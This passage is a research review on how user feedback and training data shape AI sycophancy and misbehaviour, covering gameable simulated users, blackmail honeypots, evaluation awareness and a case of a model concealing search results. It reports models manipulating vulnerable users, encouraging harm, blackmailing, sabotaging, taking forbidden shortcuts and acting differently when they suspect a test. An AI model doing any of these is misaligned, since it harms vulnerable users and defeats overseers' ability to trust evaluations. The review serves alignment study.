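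In booking assistance and action advice, the filter missed subtler manipulation. Its instructions specified that the user could not see tool errors and that hiding them was deceptive. With filtering, the booking assistant no longer learned to lie about errors, but it learned to make users doubt their plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A separate grader can therefore change which bad behavior the ratings produce without removing the incentive to behave badly.

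### The exploitation gap

Williams and colleagues tested few models, and outside the therapy setting all their users were gameable. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted three of the earlier settings, which they call Therapy Talk, Action Advice and Political QA, and made half of the users in each gameable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings.

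A different model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each reply a harmful exploitation (HEX) score from 1 to 10. In the two advice settings, the score measures how strongly the reply encourages harmful behavior. In Political QA it measures how far the reply adopts the user's politics. The exploitation gap at training step t is the difference between the average scores for gameable (G) and non-gameable (NG) users:

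gap(t) = HEX_G(t) − HEX_NG(t)

The researchers smoothed this gap over ten steps and recorded its highest value during training.

In an example from Action Advice, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin and dwells on successful people who smoke. The trained assistant answers "Go for it!" A 31-year-old parent short of sleep, whose friend has recommended smoking, asks for healthy ways to manage stress, and the assistant suggests relaxation exercises and a talk with a healthcare provider. If the two replies scored 9 and 1, the gap would be 8. If the assistant encouraged both people to smoke and scored 9 each time, the gap would be 0 despite harming more people, because the gap measures targeting rather than total harm. The two messages also differ in content as well as tone, since only the first asks for permission to smoke.

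The effect of model size depended on the setting. In Therapy Talk, larger models had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of ρ = −0.84 between size and gap. In Action Advice and Political QA, larger models had larger gaps, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. The first two correlations hold up when any one model is left out, but the Political QA correlation can fall to 0.12. Even in Therapy Talk, larger models did not always have smaller gaps. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed no gap for the first half of training, then developed a larger one than the two smaller Qwen models.

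### Why the effect of size reverses

Therapy Talk and Action Advice both involve someone considering a harmful act, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice in three steps to make it more like Therapy Talk. First they presented the chatbot as a therapist instead of a general assistant. This alone removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation. Adding notes that described gameable users as vulnerable moved the correlation a little further, but the result was unreliable. Finally they drew both groups' messages from the same pool, so that only the notes differed between the groups. The correlation then came close to the negative correlation in Therapy Talk.

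The researchers conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a statement that the user is vulnerable. Larger models are also better at detecting unstated cues, such as a tone that seeks approval, and training can teach them to exploit these cues.

An experiment by Williams and colleagues fits this account. They replaced the notes about gullibility with favorite colors, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Both cues identify a target, but a note that someone is gullible apparently also prompts caution.

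Among the 11 models, those that scored as more sycophantic on a standard test before training also developed larger gaps in Action Advice (an absolute correlation of 0.87). There was no significant relation in Therapy Talk. The other safety benchmarks mostly did not predict which models would become exploitative.

### Separating the cue from the reward

These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the user's words. When Eshuijs and colleagues recast the chatbot as a therapist, they also changed the instructions to the model that supplied the ratings. The reversal could therefore come partly from what the simulated user rewarded.

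Harmful replies also seem to have been rewarded to different degrees in the three settings. In a regression on about 15,600 replies to gameable users, the HEX score alone explained 65% of the variation in ratings in Political QA, 29% in Action Advice and 5% in Therapy Talk. Cautious phrases lowered ratings in both advice settings, while questions to the user raised them. An assistant in Therapy Talk could evidently please a gameable user by asking about their feelings without endorsing their plans, and the larger models often earned high ratings in safe ways. The researchers note that the 5% figure may be low partly because the models wrote fewer harmful replies in Therapy Talk, so it doesn't show how the simulated user would rate every possible reply.

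Williams and colleagues came closer to separating cue from reward by making half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable and non-gameable users had the same opening situations and could differ only in their feedback and later messages. The assistant behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with non-gameable users. It had to infer the user's type from the conversation, and it often guessed wrong. In another version, the opening messages gave only faint hints of the user's type and there were no notes. The assistant struggled to tell the groups apart in a single exchange but had no trouble with two.

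The reward thus gives the assistant an incentive to reply harmfully, and the user's words determine which users receive the harmful replies. The assistant can confine these replies to gameable users if it has a clear cue to identify them, but with a poor cue, some also reach users who would never have rewarded them. The color experiment shows that the cue needs no natural connection to vulnerability, as long as it predicts the ratings. A cue alone had no effect at first in the three largest Qwen models, which began Therapy Talk with a gap of zero.

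A full test would vary the simulated users' gullibility and their rating behavior separately. Some assistants would train with gullible users who rate replies honestly, and others with independent users who reward flattery. Neither study includes all these combinations, so we don't know how much each factor contributes.

### How much restraint survives

Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that samples several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those rated above the group's average. If the assistant never writes a harmful reply, GRPO can't reinforce one. Each model wrote five replies to each of about 300 prompts from gameable users, or about 1,500 replies in total. A model that encourages harm in 1% of its replies at the start would produce about 15 examples. At a rate of one in 10,000, most runs would contain none. Training can still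 lead to harmful replies gradually by rewarding milder approval first, so a low starting rate is only partial protection.

To find out whether this restraint comes from size or from earlier safety training, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter base models that had only been pretrained. Both developed gaps in Therapy Talk comparable to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as the base models showed little or no exploitation. The restraint therefore comes from safety training rather than from size alone.

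The researchers also argue that methods using replies from other sources would bypass this protection. That is plausible, but they report no experiment testing it. Williams and colleagues also trained on the assistant's own replies, and their safety-trained model still became harmful within a few rounds. Eshuijs and colleagues point to a difference in how the two methods choose examples. KTO picked the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations across many prompts, so one rare harmful reply with a very high rating could enter training. GRPO compares replies only with others to the same prompt. The studies differ in other ways too, and a direct comparison would need the same models, users and ratings.

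### Simulated and real ratings

These results depend on a model's prediction of what a person would approve of, which is less trustworthy than the measurement of harm. When Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat the approval ratings, it came within one point of Llama's rating only 12% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.57. Agreement between models was much higher when the question was concrete, with Claude's HEX scores falling within one point of GPT-4.1 mini's 82% of the time. Three of the researchers also scored 150 replies for harm, and GPT-4.1 mini's scores matched theirs about as well as their scores matched one another's.

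Eshuijs and colleagues cite Dou and colleagues as evidence that simulated feedback can closely match human judgment. Dou and colleagues compared ratings in math tutoring and document writing, adjusting for differences between individual raters. This is a sensible way to rank assistants, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can rate replies as a lonely or addicted person would.

Ordinary simulated users rate assistants too generously. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. When GPT-5.1 judged the same conversations, it overestimated people's overall ratings by 18% of the scale. Human-like writing didn't guarantee accurate ratings. UserLM-8b, a user model that Naous and colleagues trained on real chats, had an average error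 of 33% of the scale, compared with 26% for GPT-4o.

Real people can be gameable too, especially when they can't see what the assistant has done. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of three people rated customer-service conversations that an automatic check had marked as successes or failures. Of the 40 conversations they found satisfactory, 23 had failed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made the same mistake in 48% to 60% of the conversations they approved. In the booking setting, too, a confident false claim looks the same to the user as a real booking.

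In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate. They looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice or wording and there were signs of harm, often regret. People seem to rate a reply lower once they recognize the harm, but they may not yet recognize it when they rate on the spot.

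These data show that the incentive in the simulations also exists in real feedback, but they don't show how strong it is. People who ask for reassurance may give higher ratings whatever the reply, and they were not shown a better reply for comparison. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a grader trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to select replies did not substantially change how often harmful ones appeared on 360 prompts designed to elicit them. Such a grader may remove some of the incentive in raw user ratings without creating an incentive against harmful replies.

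Some users may also reward bad answers on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information through a model's replies to all users, not just those who gave the feedback.

### Small groups and average scores

Average ratings can rise while a minority of users is harmed. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and safe advice earns 4 points from them and 8 from everyone else, for an average of 7.92. If the assistant learns to give harmful advice to only the gameable users, and they rate it 8, the average rises to 8.00, which a developer who tracked only satisfaction would record as a small improvement.

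The harm is also easy to miss in an average. An assistant that encourages harmful behavior in 90% of conversations with this group and 1% of all others does so in only 2.8% of conversations overall. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. Vulnerable people are not necessarily gameable, and one in 300 is well below the smallest share that Williams and colleagues tested. Still, at that rate, a million conversations would include more than 3,000 with signs of severe vulnerability. If the number of examples matters more than their share, a large service could have enough for an assistant to learn from.

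Standard benchmarks are also weak because their prompts may not contain the cue. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks and often found little change, even when every user in training had been gameable. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. More prompts of the same kind would not have helped, because none would have described a gullible patient.

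In the discussion under their post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the character notes to the benchmark prompts would reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. That works only if testers know which cue to add, and the color experiment suggests the cue could be almost anything that predicts approval. Developers can inspect replies to the prompts used in training and compare groups of users who gave different ratings, but outside evaluators usually don't have those prompts or ratings. In the booking and action-advice settings, even a model that read the training conversations often missed the manipulation.

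## Comparisons of released datasets and model checkpoints

Researchers can also study the users' influence without building new training data. Some train models on public datasets whose users differ. Others test published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. These comparisons involve data and models that people use, but they are weaker evidence of cause because two datasets or training stages differ in many ways.

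### Stances learned from WildChat and Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on either the English part of WildChat or Alpaca. They measured stances on their 550 contested questions at many points during training and summarized the changes with two quantities. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance, such as neutrality on immigration, over a training stage:

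M = v(end) − v(start)

Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before this probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point.

On immigration, the neutral share for Llama-3-3B rose by 0.38 with WildChat and by 0.01 with Alpaca. Alpaca instead raised the share supporting immigration by 0.15. The drift time for neutrality with WildChat was 0.09, so most of the change came in the first tenth of training. That is still about 69,000 examples, more than the whole Alpaca training set.

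The researchers attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5's cautious replies. To check, they retrieved the training examples most similar to their test questions and classified the stance of each. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to take a position and 38% were balanced discussions. The refusals support the researchers' explanation because they come from the assistant's side of the dialogue.

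But GPT-3.5 can decline to give an opinion only if a user asks for one. Almost any model would write a supportive text if asked to list three benefits of immigration. The classifier also judged whole conversations, so the wording of Alpaca's requests may account for some of the dataset's supportive examples.

The missing comparison can be written out. Let N(q, r) be the rise in neutrality after training on questions q with replies from model r. The two results differ by 0.37, which is the sum of two parts:

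[N(WildChat, GPT-3.5) − N(Alpaca, GPT-3.5)] + [N(Alpaca, GPT-3.5) − N(Alpaca, davinci)]

The first part is the effect of the questions and the second is the effect of the replies. Both depend on the rise in a model trained on GPT-3.5's answers to Alpaca's questions, and Bhatia and colleagues trained no such model. If that rise were 0.30, the replies would account for 0.29 of the difference, but if it were 0.05, they would account for only 0.04. This calculation is also too simple, because GPT-4 wrote some of WildChat's replies and the WildChat training set is more than five times as large.

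### What later preference training changes

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They used DPO, PPO (a form of reinforcement learning that penalizes drifting from the starting model) and SimPO (a similar method to DPO that needs no frozen copy of that model). They describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal. That fits most of their results, but SimPO with UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.27.

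The changes were probably small because the better and worse replies in these datasets usually take similar stances. To test this, the researchers took 9,453 prompts from the same datasets and had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each. One version of the data labeled the supportive reply as preferred, and the other labeled the opposing reply as preferred. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance changed in Llama-3-3B, which they had first trained on WildChat.

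| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Both versions have the same user turns and replies, so with DPO the labels alone could turn the model for or against abortion. Unlike the comparison of WildChat with Alpaca, this is a controlled experiment, and it shows how much the grader can influence the model's values when the users stay fixed. It also shows that whether the grader's preferences have any effect can depend on the training method.

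The order of training matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a leaning toward Democratic or Republican answers to survey questions and then tried to remove it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers restored equal agreement with both parties, whatever the initial leaning. DPO on balanced answers left the models close to their initial leaning.

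Safety behavior may follow a similar pattern. In a 2026 post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to two pretrained Gemini models and compared them with the production versions. The scores were very similar on tests that included over-refusal, unsafe replies and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers do not extend this claim to other model families. The result traces these behaviors to pretraining and fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data contain both sides of the dialogue, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the user side.

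### Agreement in human preference data

An influential early explanation of sycophancy placed its source in the grader. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression then predicted which reply the human had chosen:

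P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ α_i φ_i )

Here φ_i is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does, and α_i is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply was preferred, though not always the best. The effect of any single feature was small, at most about 6 percentage points. For instance, a weight of 0.24 raises a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred, so a false reply that matched the user's views could gain from the match and lose from being false.

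This regression can't separate the effect of matching the user's views from that of matching the grader's, because the user and the grader were the same person in Anthropic's data. The features also come from existing replies, where agreement may accompany other qualities that people like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence on preference training as mostly observational, and notes that it often leaves unclear whether sycophancy grows because of the learned reward, the optimization method or their interaction.

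*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data may therefore reward agreement in particular situations without teaching flattery in general.

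### Sycophancy from one training stage to the next

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sycophancy is weak before preference training and stronger afterwards, as it should be if human preferences were its main source. The paper compares 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have public checkpoints from the stages between the base model and the final assistant.

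The researchers added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied who made it and how strongly. In some prompts the user thought, was quite sure or insisted that the answer was B. In others the user admitted to almost always being wrong, or the claim came from a professor or a stranger. A control sentence only mentioned that B was one of the options.

Counting changed answers confuses a claim's influence with the model's initial confidence, so Yao and colleagues measured the two separately:

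gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap in log probability. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of 1.1. Another gives its own answer 98% and the suggested one 0.5%, a gap of 5.3. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the claim influenced both equally.

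Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and professors had more influence than unreliable strangers. In 196 of 200 such comparisons (ten for each of five pairs of base and final models on each of four datasets), the direction was the same before and after assistant training. Training increased the gap by a factor of about 2 to 20, so final models often changed fewer answers even when the claim influenced them just as much. Some of this influence was not deference, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

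The tendency to abandon an answer after an objection developed differently during training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning onward abandoned them more often than its base model did. The final models abandoned more than half of the answers in the fifth they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% in the fifth they held most firmly. In Tülu 3, this behavior was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and weaker after DPO, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

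Naming a wrong alternative had a stronger effect. Assistant models followed "I think the answer is B" in 12% to 52% of cases when it came before the question, and in 61% to 100% when it came after their answer. For most of them, giving a firm answer did little to prevent this. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception, following the user on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy begins. Some measured whether models agree with a claim in the prompt, which starts in pretraining, and others measured whether models back down after an objection, which starts in assistant training. However, the results cover only one-letter answers and a single objection, and the second test leaves out OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

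Comparisons of released checkpoints also can't identify which part of a training stage matters. Supervised fine-tuning introduces new user turns and new replies while also teaching the model to converse. DPO has opposite effects in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, but their training recipes differ, so the cause could be the users, the models that wrote the replies or the starting point. Blank and colleagues could attribute OLMo 3's caving to the replies only because they retrained the model with the preference labels swapped.

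### The same prompts with different replies

To separate the effect of user prompts from the effect of replies, researchers need two models to answer the same prompts and one model to answer two sets of prompts. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did both in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, but measured ability instead of values. They took the opening requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed toxic conversations, and had Llama-3.1-405B and Gemma-2-27B write new replies. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.82 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on the Llama replies and 6.40 after training on the Gemma replies.

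They then compared human requests with model-written requests, keeping the replying model and the number of examples the same. Human requests scored higher both with Llama replies (6.20 against 5.61) and with Gemma replies (6.50 against 5.82). The choice of requests therefore mattered slightly more than the choice between these two models. But the best of the dataset's original 2023 replies scored only 4.15, so the replies matter much more when some of them are poor.

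The teachers' replies determined which way student models leaned on politics and religion. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite leanings answer the same 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common-sense puzzles, general knowledge and school math. Students trained on these answers leaned toward their own teacher's side for every question set, although none of the sets explicitly asks for opinions. The size of the difference varied with the set, so the questions affected how much of the leaning students picked up.

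Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a similar effect on decisions about harm. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people for the sake of a business goal and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same science questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of test scenarios after training on the cautious copy's answers, and in 31.0% after training on the other's. The training had no consistent effect on whether it refused harmful requests, and the transfer was weaker when the teachers were Mistral models. Making cautious decisions as an agent and refusing a user's request seem to be partly separate, so the replies need not shape both in the same way.

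*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), an informal report from Google DeepMind, comes closest to a full comparison for values. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, with replies from different models. They compared the resulting models with the same base model trained on Google's own prompts and replies, on three behaviors: blackmail in a honeypot scenario, disbelief that the year is 2026, and negative emotion when a user keeps saying the answer is wrong.

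Blackmail and confusion about the date depended on the replies in the training data. Both persisted when the model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to the OLMo prompts, but not when it trained on OLMo's original replies. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed from Google's to OLMo's, and which model answered them made little difference. This hints that the user's side shapes how a model reacts to repeated rejection, a question that Soligo and colleagues could not settle for Gemma. However, Google's data also contain different replies, so the frustration could come from replies that occur only on Google's prompts.

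Only 734 of the 10,000 prompts had replies that mentioned a date. When the team kept those prompts but replaced Gemini's replies with OLMo's, the date confusion disappeared. Deleting the prompts along with their replies had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 role-playing prompts.

Nobody appears to have run the full comparison for refusal or for honesty under pushback. Much of the material already exists, since *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) provides replies to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 open models. If two of those models also answered Alpaca's requests, researchers could train on all four combinations of prompt set and model and measure how much of WildChat's neutrality comes from its users.

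## What AI developers report from training their own models

The companies that build assistants choose the requests, the replies and the reward, so they can run comparisons that outsiders can't. They publish only part of this work, and outsiders can't repeat it on the same models and data. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers edited the user's side and the assistant's side of the same dialogues separately, which comes close to the missing comparison, at least for behavior in honeypot scenarios.

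### Moving the dilemma from the assistant to the user

In one of Anthropic's tests from 2025, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety dialogues were ordinary chats, whereas the test has the model act on its own with tools. The researchers suspect that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the prompt like a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

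The researchers first tried training on scenarios like those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant never chose the unethical option. This reduced the average misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15% across three honeypots, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, probably because the model's scores were a poor measure of good behavior in such situations.

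Better replies to the same kind of scenario helped much more. The researchers generated the replies with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to admit uncertainty and oppose deception, then deleted those instructions before training. The assistant turned down the bait with or without the instructions, but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons when it had them. The best set of instructions reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

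The researchers then gave the dilemma to the user in "difficult advice" dialogues, where the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. One user is responsible for the cybersecurity of a power grid. Staff there must approve any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of network capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attacks now move faster than the approvals, so the user asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to choose a number. It asks what caused the earlier outage and suggests full automation only for small measures that are easy to reverse.

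Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, although the assistant in the advice dialogues only talks and never has to act. The gap is smaller when counted in dialogues. The honeypot transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, while the power-grid dialogue, which the researchers picked at random, has a little over 1,000. If that length is typical, fewer than 3,000 advice dialogues had the same effect as about 28,000 honeypots.

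The training on advice also seems to have carried over to more situations. On a broader automated assessment, the advice-trained model scored better overall on misaligned behavior than either model trained on honeypots. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

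### Editing the requests and editing the replies

The advice dialogues differ from the honeypots in both the requests and the replies. Kutasov and colleagues tested which steps in producing the dialogues mattered by leaving some out.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the prompts and the replies. It started from a section of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and invented a user with a difficult problem. It drafted and revised the prompt, then wrote a reply after being instructed to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole dialogue with the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

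| Training data | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| Difficult advice, all steps | about 1% |
| Without revising the prompts | 2% |
| Without rewriting the replies | 19% |

The difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error. Nearly all of the benefit came from rewriting the replies. Without that step, thousands of users with well-chosen dilemmas barely improved the model, even though a model instructed to follow the constitution had written the first version of each reply.

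This is strong evidence that the replies matter, but it doesn't show that the requests matter little. The unrevised prompts pose the same dilemmas in a rougher form. Anthropic's guidance for revising them was largely about style. Anthropic told Claude that real people seldom open with "Hi there" or introduce themselves by name, and that they write shorter, messier messages with less background. It also told Claude to keep the difficult decisions. The experiment therefore tests whether polishing the user's message helps, and in dialogues of this kind polishing made no detectable difference.

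Measuring the effect of the dilemmas would take a third dataset, with ordinary requests about recipes or spreadsheets and replies rewritten just as carefully. The closest comparison is with the honeypots, where reaching 1% took many more dialogues, even with thoughtful replies. This suggests that the kind of request matters, but the honeypot replies had only the added instructions and no rewriting, so some of the difference could come from the replies.

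Training on text without a simulated user can also improve behavior. In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, followed by a generic set of chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. When they turned such documents into chats in which the assistant gave the same information in answer to a user's question, the model learned the facts less reliably. The researchers think that answering questions on an unfamiliar subject may teach the assistant to make things up. Replacing the advice with documents takes a lot of text, however, since the collections ran to hundreds of millions of tokens.

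### The same user messages in a different setting

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment that used the same user messages in two versions. In the basic version, the user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, and the system prompt is short or missing. The other version adds tool descriptions and has longer, more varied system prompts, some of which describe circumstances that supposedly make it acceptable to help. The tools are never useful for the request, and the assistant is always talking to a person.

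Mixing in the second version made the model improve faster on the honeypots, an effect the researchers call small but significant. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it's unclear which helped. Still, the result shows that a collection of user messages can leave a gap that no change to the users would reveal. A model that has refused harmful requests only in plain chats may not behave as well when it has tools, much as models in the WildJailbreak experiments learned to refuse one style of request but not another.

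One system prompt in the honeypot experiments, which the researchers called "ruthless", worked in the opposite way from the rest. It told the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Placing it before well-behaved replies during training reduced misbehavior further. This reverses inoculation prompting and fits the prediction that a model learns more from a good reply when the prompt pushes it harder toward bad behavior. However, the pressure came from the system prompt rather than from an insistent user.

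### When the request looks like a test

Training on tempting situations can also teach a model to recognize them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned increasingly often during training that it might be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved moderately more often, so some of its good behavior probably depended on that recognition.

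For the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the kinds of training data that it suspected of causing the problem. According to the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic never trained it on honeypot-like prompts. Anthropic instead used requests from users who could conveniently solve a problem by acting unethically, as in the difficult-advice dialogues.

At first this seemed to work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an early version of Opus 4.5 for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models acted as research assistants in an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. By the end of training, however, Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about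 as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

Anthropic can't fully explain the increase, but suspects it comes from training the model to consider the motives behind users' prompts. A model that considers why someone would describe such a tempting situation will sometimes conclude that the person is testing it. In training, this is often correct, because many of the difficult users are invented to see how the model responds. The same habit is useful when a real user hides a harmful purpose, so a developer can't simply train it away.

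Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness influenced Opus 4.5's behavior noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's, although it used somewhat different methods for the two models. Suppressing the internal activity related to this awareness did not change how often Opus 4.5 sabotaged research or framed someone for crimes, and it slightly increased blackmail. In broader audits, the suppression modestly increased misbehavior, but suppressing random internal features also increased it, to a lesser degree.

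Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, to check whether it suspected a test without saying so. In transcripts from the blackmail and sabotage tests, the simulated user sometimes wrote "this is a test", and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the conversation. Similar messages appeared in some training dialogues about users' well-being.

The technique also helped Anthropic examine a case of concealment. During an audit, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched the web for progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The search returned fake news that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the model left this out of its summary to the user. When Anthropic had the model continue as the user, one simulated user asked whether the search had found anything surprising, then claimed to be a researcher who had planted the false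 stories. In a second transcript, the assistant had failed to mention a file's instructions for escaping its restrictions. The simulated user was noticeably concerned in 5 of 10 samples, and in all 10 when the researchers began the user's message with "Why are you".

These messages are evidence that the model associates such conversations with tests and can represent the omission as a problem. They are weaker evidence about the users in its training data, given the result of Nguyen's coin-flip experiment.

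More realistic simulated users can remove some of the clues that a conversation is a test. Souly and colleagues rebuilt their test environment to resemble real coding sessions. Asked to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, the best model was right only 62% of the time on ordinary tasks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. Even a simulated user that writes exactly like a real one can reveal the test by asking for something real users rarely ask for.

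Evaluation awareness has continued to grow in later models. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that, up from 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behavior or in which direction.

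A small outside experiment suggests that the change can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when one sentence told it that its task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Neither report identifies which part of the training is responsible, so the role of the user turns in these newer models is unknown.

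### Turning real objections into training scenarios

Anthropic's work on sycophancy started from real users' behavior. The company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Typical failures were agreeing that a partner was at fault after hearing one side, or reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

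The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user didn't. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, which is plausible given the experiments on persuasion. But part of the difference may come from the measure, because the grader checked whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that way if the user never challenges it. Some users may also have objected because Claude's first answer was poor.

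Pushback also explains little of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship advice. People pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. If pushback makes sycophancy 9 percentage points more likely, that difference would raise the rate by about half a point, but the gap between relationship advice and the overall average is 16 points. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in this area, or something else matters more, such as the one-sided stories.

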